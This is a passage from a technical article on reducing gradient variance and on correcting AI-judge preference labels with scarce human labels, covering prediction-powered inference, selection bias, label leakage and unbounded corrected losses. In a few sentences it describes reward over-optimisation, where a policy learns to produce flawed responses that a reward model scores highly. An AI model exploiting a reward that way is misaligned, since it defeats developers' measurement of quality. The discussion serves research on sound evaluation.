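Like Q-Prop, other action-dependent baselines have been disappointing. Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the policy gradient into the parts that come from the situations the policy encountered, the actions it chose and what happened afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can remove only the part that comes from the choice of action. On a simulated humanoid robot, later events contributed so much more variance than the choice of action that even a perfect baseline of this kind would barely have helped.

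With a less noisy estimate of the return, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total variance. But the versions that Tucker and colleagues could learn left about as much noise as an ordinary baseline, which ignores the action. Improving the ordinary baseline seemed likely to help more. They also found code that fitted the baseline to a batch and then used it on the same batch. A flexible enough network can then match the scores exactly and reduce the learning signal to zero. Fine-tuning a judge on the same labels used to measure its error carries the same risk.

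If a language model's whole response to a single prompt counts as one action, only the scoring follows it, whereas a robot's movement is followed by further events that add noise. The only noise left after the response is disagreement among raters, so a judge that can tell good responses from bad ones can help more. Tucker and colleagues themselves expected action-dependent baselines to help where one action strongly affects the outcome.

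### When the exact value function isn't the best choice

We can also treat the policy as making a sequence of decisions, such as choosing one token after another, with a single score at the end. The best-known action-dependent baseline for this case is the action-value function Q, the expected final score given the choices so far, including the current one. For each decision, the estimator multiplies the score minus Q by the gradient of that decision's log-probability, then adds the average of Q times this gradient over all the options the policy could have chosen. Any approximation of Q keeps the estimate unbiased, so a developer can learn one from past scores.

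*Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that even the exact Q can leave avoidable noise in the gradient when decisions share parameters. The exact Q minimises the noise in each decision's own term, but the gradient adds these terms together, and noise in one can offset noise in another.

The example has two decisions, b₁ and b₂, each 1 with probability ½. One parameter θ controls both probabilities, and the score is 1 only if both decisions are 1. The gradient of each decision's log-probability is b − ½, and the true gradient of the average score is ¼. Plain REINFORCE estimates this gradient as 1 when both decisions are 1 and as 0 otherwise.

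For the first decision, the exact Q is b₁/2, because the second succeeds half the time. For the second decision, Q is b₁b₂, which is the final score itself. The first decision then contributes

(b₁/2)·(b₂ − ½) + 1/8

and the second contributes b₁/4. Both are still random. The first depends on what the policy chooses later, and the second on what it chose earlier, since the second decision matters only if the first was 1.

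Zhao and colleagues now add ¼ to the first Q and b₁/2 to the second. Neither addition depends on the current choice, so each is just an extra ordinary baseline and causes no bias. Together they subtract

¼·(b₁ − ½) + (b₁/2)·(b₂ − ½)

from the estimate, which cancels everything random in it.

| Decisions (b₁, b₂) | REINFORCE | Exact Q | Exact Q with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
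| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Variance | 3/16 | 3/64 | 0 |

In one example, the exact Q removes three quarters of the variance of REINFORCE, and the correction removes the rest. In another, the exact Q doesn't reduce the variance, and the correction removes all of it, regardless of the number of decisions.

A perfect correction isn't possible in real networks, partly because it would require knowing the expected score after every possible choice. Zhao and colleagues therefore restrict the correction to directions the network's gradient can take. For each row of a weight matrix, the gradient from one decision lies along the input to that layer, and the method removes the part of the remaining noise that lies in the same direction. If two decisions have perpendicular inputs or use separate parameters, the method has nothing to remove, and the exact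 Q is already the best choice within this family. In an example with two decisions, the method removes a share of the variance equal to the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs.

They tested the method on three tasks in which a solver or a software agent supplied the score:

- A network predicted the returns of 12 assets, and the score measured the quality of the portfolio that a solver built from them.
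- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct filled four slots with tools for an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. Only one to three of the 256 possible configurations succeeded on each task.
- A language model chose one of five scheduling rules for each of four groups of machines, and the score was higher for a shorter schedule.

On all three tasks, the estimator with Q learned faster than REINFORCE and the standard baselines, including GRPO, and the correction improved it further. The gain was smallest in scheduling, where even a mediocre plan earns a partial score, which gives the policy some information. In the tool-selection test, which also measured the variance directly, the correction lowered it at every stage of training. In these tasks, a few discrete or numerical choices strongly affect the result, which may explain why Q helped more than on Tucker and colleagues' robots.

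The method used a reward model fitted to past scores, which serves much like an AI judge. In the tool test, the method gave little benefit until the past data contained about one expected success per task. A policy choosing configurations at random would need roughly 85 to 256 trials to reach that level.

Applying the correction to ordinary text would be much harder. In the experiments with language models, the researchers could list every complete sequence of decisions because there were at most 625, but that number grows exponentially with sequence length. They suggest instead sampling one continuation for each option at each decision, which keeps the estimate unbiased but removes less noise, and leave this to future work. For a response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this would still take about 26 million continuations.

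Zhao and colleagues also assume that the same decisions always receive the same score. Independent noise in the scoring adds variance that the correction can't remove, so the variance from disagreement among human raters would remain even if the developer could do the computation.

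## What can make the corrected estimate biased after all?

The correction relies on the judge being equally wrong, on average, on the labelled pairs and on the further pairs. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) lists two assumptions for estimating an average: both samples come from the same distribution, and the predictor is independent of the data in the estimate. For preference data, this comes to five requirements:

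1. Humans label a random subset of the pairs, or one drawn with known probabilities.
2. The prompts and responses in both sets come from the same distribution.
3. The developer did not train or select the judge on the labels that correct it.
4. The same judge scores both sets, with the same prompt and settings.
5. The developer does not clip, normalise, exponentiate or rank the estimate afterwards.

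### Choosing which pairs humans label

Developers often want to focus human effort on the hardest pairs. Suppose half the pairs in the running example are easy and half are hard, and that the judge picks the first response 12 points too often on the easy pairs and 4 points too often on the hard ones. Its average error is still 8 points. If humans label only hard pairs, the measured error is 4 points, and PPI gives 0.68 − 0.04 = 0.64 instead of 0.60. Labeling more hard pairs would reduce the uncertainty around 0.64 but wouldn't correct the bias.

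With λ below 1, the estimate also depends on which responses people prefer in the hard pairs. If they prefer the first response in 50% of hard pairs and 70% of easy ones, the human labels alone give 0.50, and λ = 0.6 gives 0.584. That is closer to the truth than the PPI estimate, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

Selection can also happen by accident. Raters may skip long or technical responses, or a developer may throw out pairs that two raters disagreed on.

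The remedy is to decide each pair's chance of a human label in advance, record it, and weight the labels by its inverse. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this estimate:

average over all pairs of [F + (Y − F)·s/π]

Here π is the pair's probability of getting a human label, and s is 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't. For every pair, s/π averages 1, so the bracket averages Y. If every pair has the same π, the formula reduces to PPI. Lee and Kim make the same connection starting from PPI, identifying its measured error as a Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the standard inverse-weighted average in survey statistics.

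Suppose the developer has 10,000 pairs and labels 3% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones, which gives about 150 hard labels and 50 easy ones. The judge's average error on these 200 pairs is 6 points, so the estimate is 0.62 if the developer doesn't correct for the uneven selection. Weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling rate makes each hard label count for about 33 pairs and each easy label for 100. The weighted error is 8 points, which brings the estimate back to 0.60.

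Inverse weighting removes the bias but can add noise. Each pair contributes its squared error divided by π to the variance, so the best π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For 0/1 labels, the expected squared error is the rate of disagreement. The table is based on a hypothetical judge that disagrees with humans on 12% of easy pairs and 28% of hard ones, which averages to the usual 20%. Every row uses about 200 labels.

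| Hard pairs labelled | Easy pairs labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.0317 |
| 2.4% (best) | 1.6% (best) | 0.0310 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0327 |
| 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0798 |
| 2.95% | 1.05% | 0.0324 |

Even the best choice barely improves on random labelling here, and tripling the rate on hard pairs makes the estimate worse. In the fourth row, about five easy labels represent 5,000 pairs, so a single disagreement moves the estimate by ten points. The last row is the average of the first and fourth. Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing with random labelling in this way because it keeps every probability well above zero.

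Selective labelling gains more when the judge is almost always right on a large, recognisable group of pairs. Zrnic and Candès report experiments in which it saved over 80% of the labels that a human-only estimate would need. But the developer has to know where the judge is likely to be wrong, and language models are often overconfident. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a predictor trained on very few responses. Its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people by them gave a smaller effective sample size than choosing people at random. The confidence intervals still reached their 90% coverage target, so the poor scores added noise but not bias. Their method estimates the predictor's errors and uses those estimates to choose a mixture of selective and random labelling.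 It did better than either approach alone in this test.

Weighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of being labelled, so it can't fix the example where humans saw only hard pairs. A developer can easily check for biased selection by comparing the judge's average on the labelled pairs, with inverse weights if they were used, with its average on all pairs. For 200 randomly chosen labels, a gap of more than about 6.5 points is a warning. The check misses any selection that leaves the judge's average unchanged, so reserving part of the labelling budget for a purely random batch is safer.

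Some methods choose which pairs humans label with a different aim. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a routing scheme that splits a preference dataset between human raters and a language model. HyPER trains a regression to predict a reward model's RewardBench score from the number of pairs of each type that go to humans. It simulates many possible splits and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. On MultiPref, a dataset of over 10,000 pairs with both human and GPT-4 labels, sending about 37% of pairs to humans worked better than using human labels for every pair. Human labels helped most on pairs with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests.

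HyPER is not presented as unbiased. The remaining AI labels are not corrected, and the human labels cover the kinds of pair the router tends to send to humans. A developer who later used those human labels to measure the judge's error would repeat the mistake with the hard pairs. A developer can combine routing with correction by also sending a small random sample of pairs to humans and using only that sample for the correction.

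### Old labels and a changing model

A judge's average error depends on the responses it compares, even if the judge itself doesn't change. In the running example, the judge picks the tested model's response 90% of the time when humans prefer it (0.54/0.60) and 35% of the time when humans prefer the other response (0.14/0.40). Suppose further training raises the model's true win rate from 60% to 80%, and these two rates stay the same. The judge now picks the model's response in 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 79% of pairs, so its error goes from 8 points too high to 1 point too low. A developer who still subtracts 8 points gets 71%, which misses nearly half of the improvement.

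Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyse this failure. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, which uses the judge's two rates instead of its average error:

(judge's average − false-positive rate)/(true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the improved model, this gives (0.79 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 0.80, the right answer. In a simulation where only the true success rate differed between the two sets, this estimate stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased.

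But the division makes the estimate noisier, because it magnifies every error in the numerator. With an even win rate and equal accuracy on wins and losses, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that a judge needs about 85% accuracy before this method beats human labels alone. For PPI at full weight, the threshold is 75%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this method, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

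The method also assumes that the two rates stay constant. That is reasonable when the mix of good and bad responses changes, but much less so when a policy learns to write the kind of bad response that the judge scores as good. The false-positive rate then rises, and the old labels can't reflect the increase.

Another repair is to reweight the old pairs to resemble the new ones, as DDPO does with density ratios. The weights quickly become too variable as the policy moves. Suppose the new policy's log-probability for each token differs from the old one's by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, or roughly 10% per token. For a pair of 200-token responses, the log of the weight then has a variance of 400 × 0.01 = 4. If the log-weights are roughly normal, 500 old labels provide about as much information as 500/exp(4), or nine, new ones, and at 20% per token they provide almost no information.

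In most cases, then, the developer needs new human labels on the current policy's responses. The developer can't reliably detect from a small batch that the old correction has failed. With 200 old labels and 200 new ones, the nine-point change in the judge's error is only about 2.2 standard errors. The judge's average is a more sensitive warning, because it moved from 68% to 79% and its standard error over 10,000 pairs is under half a point. The shift doesn't prove that the old correction is wrong, but it means the old labelled pairs no longer represent the current responses.

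The same problem arises when a developer borrows a correction from another task. If the judge scores 12 points too high on one task and 4 points too high on another, subtracting the pooled average of 8 points leaves the first estimate 4 points too high and the second 4 points too low. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) avoid this bias in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They use the other tasks to learn how the judge's scores translate into human scores, apply that translation to the task at hand, and measure the remaining error on that task's own labels. A poor translation makes the estimate noisier but not biased. They also prove that a translation that only shifts or rescales the scores gains nothing over PPI++ in large samples. The other tasks help only if they reveal a curved relationship, such as when people give nearly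 the same rating to outputs the judge scores at 0.6 and 0.9.

### A judge that has already seen the labels

The corrected estimate can be biased if developers use the same few hundred human labels to fine-tune the judge and to measure its error. Suppose the fine-tuned judge memorises all 200 labels. It then makes no errors on the labelled pairs, so the measured error is zero and the correction does nothing. If the judge still picks the first response 8 points too often on new pairs, the estimate is 8 points too high, at 0.68. The usual formula also puts the noise from the labelled pairs at zero, so the confidence interval is very narrow and centred on the wrong value.

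The simple remedy is to train on half the labels and measure the error on the other half. With λ = 1, this raises the standard error from 0.031 to 0.044 unless training improves the judge enough to compensate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid most of that loss with cross-fitting:

1. Split the labelled pairs at random into K groups, such as ten groups of 20.
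2. Train K copies of the judge, each on all the groups except one.
3. Score each labelled pair with the copy that did not train on it, and average F − Y over all 200 pairs. This is the measured error.
4. Score the further pairs with all K copies, average the scores, and subtract the measured error.

Each copy was trained on neither its held-out group nor the further pairs, so its average score is the same on both and its bias cancels. Each copy trains on 180 of the 200 labels, and all 200 help to measure the error. On the Amazon deforestation data, with 319 to 957 field labels, cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than both data splitting and the field labels alone. The intervals also varied less from one random split to the next.

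*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the same estimate with a correction weight. Its variance formula assumes that the K copies become nearly identical as the labels accumulate. A developer can check this by comparing the copies' scores on the further pairs. The main drawback for language models is the extra computation, since ten copies require ten fine-tuning runs and ten scores for every further pair. Using two or three copies takes less computation, but each is then trained on fewer labels.

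Choosing a judge prompt based on the labelled pairs is also a form of training, and it can bias the corrected estimate. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true bias of 8 points, and keeps the one with the smallest measured bias on the 200 labelled pairs. Each measurement has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the chosen prompt's measured bias would average about 2.2 points, and the corrected estimate would be 0.658. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller, but in the same direction. Labelled pairs used as examples in the judge's prompt cause the same problem, so the developer should leave them out of the correction.

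A developer can check for this kind of leak by comparing the judge's agreement with humans on the labelled pairs to its agreement on a fresh batch not used for training or prompt selection. If agreement is much lower on the fresh batch, the correction was too small, the interval was too narrow, or both.

### Changing the judge between the two sets

The judge's bias cancels only if it is the same in both AI averages. Suppose a developer scores the 200 labelled pairs in March and the other 10,000 in June, after the provider has updated the model. The March version picks the first response in 68% of pairs and the June version in 65%. The June version is closer to the human rate of 60%, but the change lowers the full-weight estimate to 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. With weight λ, the bias is λ times the change in the judge's average.

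Small changes to the prompt can also bias the corrected estimate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested whether the example verdicts in a judge's prompt influence its own verdicts. Examples weighted towards acceptance made the judge more lenient, while no mix in the tested range made it stricter. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four random draws of them. For the corrected estimate, keeping the prompt the same matters more than balancing the examples, because the leniency cancels if the judge uses the same prompt on the human-labelled and AI-only data. It may not cancel if a developer redraws the examples between the two.

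The order of the responses should also be set by the same rule in the labelled pairs and the rest. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position by 19 points, so always showing the tested model first in the labelled pairs but randomising the order in the rest would add a bias of up to 19 points times λ.

This requirement is the easiest to meet. The developer can mix the two sets, score them in one run with a fixed model version, and store the scores. If the version has to change, the developer can rescore the 200 labelled pairs using only AI calls, since the human labels are still valid. Before adding new pairs, the developer can rescore a few dozen old ones to check whether the model has changed while keeping the same name.

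### Clipping, exponentiating and ranking

Applying a nonlinear function to an unbiased estimate usually gives a biased estimate of that function of the true value. For example, if a reward is 0 and its estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, exp(estimate) averages about 1.54, whereas exp(reward) is 1.

Clipping estimates to the possible range can also bias them. A corrected estimate can fall outside that range because the correction subtracts one noisy number from another. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the corrected estimate of its failure rate is −2% or +4% with equal probability. Setting negative values to zero makes the average 2%, twice the true rate. Clipping brings each negative estimate closer to the truth, so it is harmless in a single report, but the biases add up when a developer clips many small estimates and then sums them.

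Choosing the model with the highest corrected estimate biases that estimate upward. If ten models all have a true win rate of 60% and each corrected estimate has an independent standard error of 2.8 points, the highest estimate is 64.4% on average. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the winner with half of the labels and estimating its win rate with the other half. Dividing by a noisy standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also introduce bias because it is nonlinear.

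For a smooth curve, the bias is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the estimate, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error. With 200 labels, converting the corrected win rate of 0.60 into a Bradley–Terry margin gives a bias of about 0.001, compared with a standard error of 0.12. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations with n = 1,000 in which the bias was close to zero for true-positive rates, false-positive rates and the area under the ROC curve, none of which is a simple average.

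The bias matters more in training, where developers may apply the curve to small batches or single responses. With 16 labels, the bias in the margin is about 0.017, and averaging over more batches removes the noise but not this bias. The problem is worse with exponentials, such as the exp(reward/β) that determines the best policy under a drift penalty. If β = 0.1 and the reward has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponential averages 65% too high. Across many responses with independent noise, the ones with the noisiest reward estimates would get too much probability in total.

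It is therefore better to keep the calculation linear as long as possible, averaging over all the data and applying the nonlinear function once at the end. Where that isn't practical, the developer can estimate the variance and subtract the approximate bias.

### Too few labels to trust the weight

An estimate can meet all five requirements and still be worse than one based on the human labels alone. The earlier thresholds for PPI++ come from the error in estimating λ, which Mani and colleagues explain in terms of the covariance between human and AI labels. If the typical error in the estimated covariance is larger than the covariance itself, cross-fitted PPI++ has a higher variance than the estimate from human labels alone.

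This is why, for the judge with 65% agreement, splitting helped with 200 labels but not with 20. That judge's true covariance with the human labels is 0.057. When 20 labels are split into two halves, the covariance estimate from each half uses ten pairs and has a standard error of 0.077, so the weight is mostly noise. With 200 labels, each half has 100 pairs and the standard error drops to 0.023.

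Even with a strong predictor, the corrected estimate needs a minimum number of labels. In the protein experiments, the cross-fitted version needed about 20 labels to beat using the true labels alone, and the version without splitting needed about 10. With weaker predictions, both needed more.

A sample too small to estimate the win rate is also too small to measure the judge's accuracy, so the labels can't be used to check whether there are enough of them. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for the judge's accuracy, based on earlier tasks, and calculating the exact variance of each method across that range. For 0/1 labels, this requires only the number of labels, how often the judge gives a 1, and how often humans agree with each verdict. In their illustration, PPI++ was best across the whole range with 50 labels, but no single method was best across the range with 20.

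This argument also applies to gradients, which are often estimated from small batches. If gradients were normally distributed, tuning λ on a batch of 16 human labels would reduce variance only when the correlation between human and AI gradients exceeded about 0.27, or 0.41 if the batch were split so that each half used a λ tuned on the other. Learning λ from earlier batches avoids most of the variance that this tuning adds.

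Developers with a large set of old human labels can test the whole procedure on them. Lee and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena, using a random 10% of the human labels to correct GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on the other 90% and comparing the result with the human answer. They repeated this 100 times for each of six models, and their 95% intervals contained the human answer 95% to 99% of the time. This kind of test can reveal leaked labels, nonlinear steps and samples that are too small, but not selective labelling, a changed policy or a changed judge, because those problems can't arise when one dataset is split at random and scored in one run.

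## Does an unbiased estimate produce a better model?

If a developer meets all five requirements for an unbiased estimate, the corrected loss is right on average across the datasets the developer might have collected. This holds for any parameter setting fixed before the data are collected. But the developer has only one dataset, and training uses it to choose the parameter setting.

### The loss at the setting training selects

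Let L(θ) be the true average human loss at parameter setting θ, and let L̂(θ) be the corrected loss. Let θ* be the setting with the lowest true loss and θ̂ the setting with the lowest corrected loss, which is the one training looks for. By definition, L̂(θ̂) is no higher than L̂(θ*). Since θ* doesn't depend on the data, L̂(θ*) averages L(θ*), and no setting has a lower true loss than θ*. Therefore

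average of L̂(θ̂) ≤ L(θ*) ≤ average of L(θ̂)

The corrected loss at the end of training is too low on average, even though it was unbiased at every fixed setting.

Unbiased weights don't necessarily give the best model either. Frankel and colleagues trained models with many fixed combinations of their weights a and b, at two levels of judge bias. The most accurate model never had a = 1, the value that makes the gradient unbiased. With an accurate judge, the best weights were close to using AI labels alone, and with a biased judge they were a compromise between human and AI labels.

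### A loss with no lower limit

A loss based on human labels alone is also too optimistic after training, but it can't fall below zero. The corrected loss can. A labelled pair contributes

(1 − λ)·log(1 + exp(m)) − (Y − λF)·m

If the human and the judge agree, the contribution is 1 − λ times the ordinary loss, so it is never negative for λ up to 1. If the human picks the first response (Y = 1) and the judge picks the second (F = 0), the contribution is (1 − λ)·log(1 + exp(m)) − m. At large margins, log(1 + exp(m)) is almost equal to m, so the contribution is close to −λm and keeps falling as m grows. If the human and the judge swap choices, it falls without limit as m goes to minus infinity.

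Because of this, a flexible model can reduce the corrected loss by memorising a few pairs. For example, there might be 200 labelled pairs, with human and AI labels agreeing on 80% of them, and λ = 0.6. Before training, every margin is zero and the corrected loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the margins of the 40 disputed pairs to 10 in the human's direction and changes nothing else, each of those pairs contributes −6 and the corrected loss falls to −0.56. The true loss on new pairs is still 0.69, because their margins are still zero.

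DPO can produce margins this large. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues use, a margin of 10 requires a difference of 100 between the two log-probability ratios. If the rejected response has 200 tokens, making each token about 40% less likely is enough.

*Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) traces negative losses of this kind to subtracting one estimated average from another. Both averages are non-negative, but their difference can be negative in a finite sample.

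### The same failure in positive-unlabelled learning

Researchers met this problem earlier in positive-unlabelled learning, where a developer has some items known to be positive and many items without labels. With no known negatives, the developer estimates the loss on negatives by treating every unlabelled item as negative, then subtracting the part of the loss that comes from hidden positives. The developer estimates that part from the known positives. The resulting estimate of the loss is unbiased for any fixed classifier.

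Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* to train a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They had 100 known positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way on 100 positives and 50 negatives. On new images, the unbiased method did better early in training and worse by the end. The loss function was bounded, so overfitting can happen even when the loss can't fall forever.

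Their remedy is to replace the estimated loss on negative examples with zero whenever it falls below zero. During training, if the estimate for a batch falls below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. The corrected estimate is biased upwards, because replacing negative values with zero can only raise it, but the bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, provided the true loss on negative examples is above zero. Despite this bias, the classifier trained this way had the lowest final loss on new images.

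*An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) later reported the same pattern, with accuracy rising for about 20 passes through the data, then declining once the training loss had gone below zero. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) corrects for this by taking the absolute value of each term that could become negative, and shows that the error bound still shrinks at the same rate. However, *ESA* (2024) points out that avoiding negative losses doesn't stop the minimum from shifting, so the model can misclassify items near the decision boundary.

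A developer could put a similar floor under the corrected loss, and the floor can be higher than zero because people disagree. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer the first response in one kind of pair and 30% do in the other, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.47. A corrected loss well below that is a sign of overfitting. The developer could check more directly by holding back some human labels and stopping training when the ordinary loss on them starts to rise.

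### Unbiased losses in preference training

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, applied Kiryo and colleagues' remedy to preference training. They adapted a language model to one user by treating that user's past writing as positive and other users' writing as unlabelled. Their loss subtracts the preferences the users share, with a floor of zero on the difference. On five writing tasks, the method scored higher than two similar methods that lack both the subtraction and the floor, so the comparison doesn't show how much the floor contributed.

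A closer parallel to the corrected loss comes from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. Their method, rDPO, assumes that a known fraction ε of preference labels has been flipped at random. Write ℓ(m) for the logistic loss when the margin favours the labelled response by m. The rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε)

At any fixed parameter setting, the rDPO loss averaged over the random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. But it subtracts a loss term, so it falls without limit as m grows. At ε = 0.2, its slope approaches −1/3, whereas the slope of the ordinary DPO loss approaches zero. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that rDPO has a related weakness, in that a mislabelled pair's influence on the model doesn't vanish, however large the implicit reward of the wrongly preferred response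 becomes.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this loss with ordinary training and with their own bounded loss in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. The table gives win rates in per cent against the starting model, judged by GPT-5. To test a reward model, they sampled 20 responses to each prompt and kept the one it scored highest. The first four rows average over dialogue and summarisation tasks with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. The last four use UltraFeedback.

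| What the loss trained | Ordinary loss | Unbiased loss | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| Reward model, Qwen 3 1.7B | 63.9 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.4 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| DPO, Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.9 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| Reward model, Qwen 3 8B | 54.3 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
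| DPO, Qwen 3 8B | 56.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 |

The unbiased loss helped DPO in every setting, even though it has no lower limit. For reward models, its effect ranged from a drop of five points to a gain of almost ten. The bounded loss did best in all eight rows, but some of its leads are under two points and the tables give no standard errors.

Wang and colleagues also call their bounded loss unbiased, by which they mean that its minimum is in the right place. If the flip rate ε is correct, their loss equals −log[(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)] plus a constant, where p is the model's probability for the labelled response. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected this loss because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. In these tests, a biased loss estimate with the right minimum produced better models than an unbiased one.

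A model can still overfit a bounded loss. *Label Noise* (2023) calculates how far overfitting can lower the same kind of loss when every item has one correct label and 40% of labels are flipped. A model that hasn't seen the labels can't get the loss below 0.673, but one that memorises them can reach 0.511. Memorising would bring the ordinary loss down to zero, and the rDPO loss would fall without limit.

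None of these experiments uses human labels to correct an AI judge's labels. They show what a subtracted loss can do in preference training, but the effect could be larger or smaller with that correction.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward

Choosing among finished models has a similar effect to choosing among parameter settings. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good models, the overstatement is 4.4 points with the correction and would be 5.3 points with human labels alone, so the correction reduces it only in proportion to the standard error. With 100 models, the overstatement would be 7.1 points even with the correction.

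Reinforcement learning selects far more strongly, because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If this goes too far, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for this reward over-optimisation in 2023. Frankel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that learned from their own outputs stopped improving or got worse, partly because they exploited the reward.

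This can happen when developers sample several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. In an invented example, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. One response in 1,000 has a flaw that leads the reward model to score it 10, although its true quality is −5.

| Responses sampled per prompt | Chance that one has the flaw | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true quality |
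|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 2% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 5% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

This reward model is nearly unbiased over the policy's ordinary responses, since the flaw raises its average score by only 0.015. Subtracting 0.015 from every score would make it exactly unbiased but wouldn't change which response scores highest. The developer needs the reward model to be accurate on the highest-scoring responses, and an unbiased average doesn't ensure that.

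### When the raters are wrong

The correction treats the human label as the truth. Suppose one answer is confident but contains a hidden mistake, and the other is correct but hesitant. Raters prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, while an AI judge that can check the facts prefers it only 20% of the time. The correction treats this 40-point difference as bias in the judge and removes it. A reward model trained on the AI labels alone would favour the correct answer by a margin of about 1.4. One trained on the corrected loss would favour the wrong answer by about 0.4, and collecting more human labels would make that estimate more precise without fixing the error.

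Smaller errors of this kind appear in ordinary preference data. The annotators in Soumik's formatting experiment chose markdown 57% of the time. Using their choices to correct an AI judge would remove most of its preference for markdown, but would leave the seven points by which the annotators' rate exceeds 50%.

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy, and attribute the errors to carelessness, lack of expertise and social bias. Careless slips are the easiest to correct. If raters randomly pick the wrong button 20% of the time, a true 90% preference looks like 74%. A developer who knows the slip rate can recover the original figure by calculating (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90.

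But a 74% share could also mean that 26% of people really prefer the other response, and we can't tell which explanation is right from one label per pair. Wang and colleagues assume that every pair has a single correct answer, so they treat all disagreement as noise. With the flip rate set at 20%, their loss would treat a real 80% majority as unanimous and push the margin towards infinity.

If most raters make the same mistake, neither a flip rate nor a control variate can reveal it. The developer needs better labels, for example from experts or raters with more time and reference material. If these better labels are scarce, the developer can use them as Y and treat ordinary human labels as a cheaper, possibly biased source. The chain of judges that Zhang and colleagues describe would work this way, with experts labelling the fewest pairs, ordinary raters more, and an AI judge the most.

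A less expensive first step is to have an expert review the pairs on which the human and the judge disagree, which in the running example are 40 of the 200 labelled pairs. The review would show how often the correction moves the judge towards a mistake, although it would miss pairs on which the human and the judge are both wrong.

### Faults too rare to label

Some faults matter even if they appear in only one response in 1,000. A random sample of 200 human labels misses such a fault 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). The sample covariance between the human and AI scores is then zero, so PPI++ sets λ to zero and gives an estimated failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. Yet finding no failures in 200 responses is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the developer needs about 3,000 labels.

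The correction works only on average over datasets, but a model is trained on just one. Suppose the fault appears in one pair in 1,000 and the judge always prefers the faulty response. With 10,000 AI-only pairs, about ten will train the model to prefer the fault. In 82% of possible datasets, no human label contradicts them. In most of the rest, one does, and at full weight it counts as much as 50 AI-labelled pairs, far more than is needed to offset the ten. There are 0.2 such labels per dataset on average, and 0.2 × 50 = 10, which exactly cancels the judge's error.

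The judge is more useful here as a detector. Suppose it flags 80% of faulty responses and 0.5% of good ones. Among 10,000 responses, it would flag about 58, including eight of the ten faulty ones, and humans could check them all. If humans spent the other 142 of their 200 labels on a random sample of the 9,942 unflagged responses, they would have only about a 3% chance of finding either of the two remaining faulty ones. The developer would find most of the faults but would still know little about the kinds the judge misses.

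### Averages that hide groups

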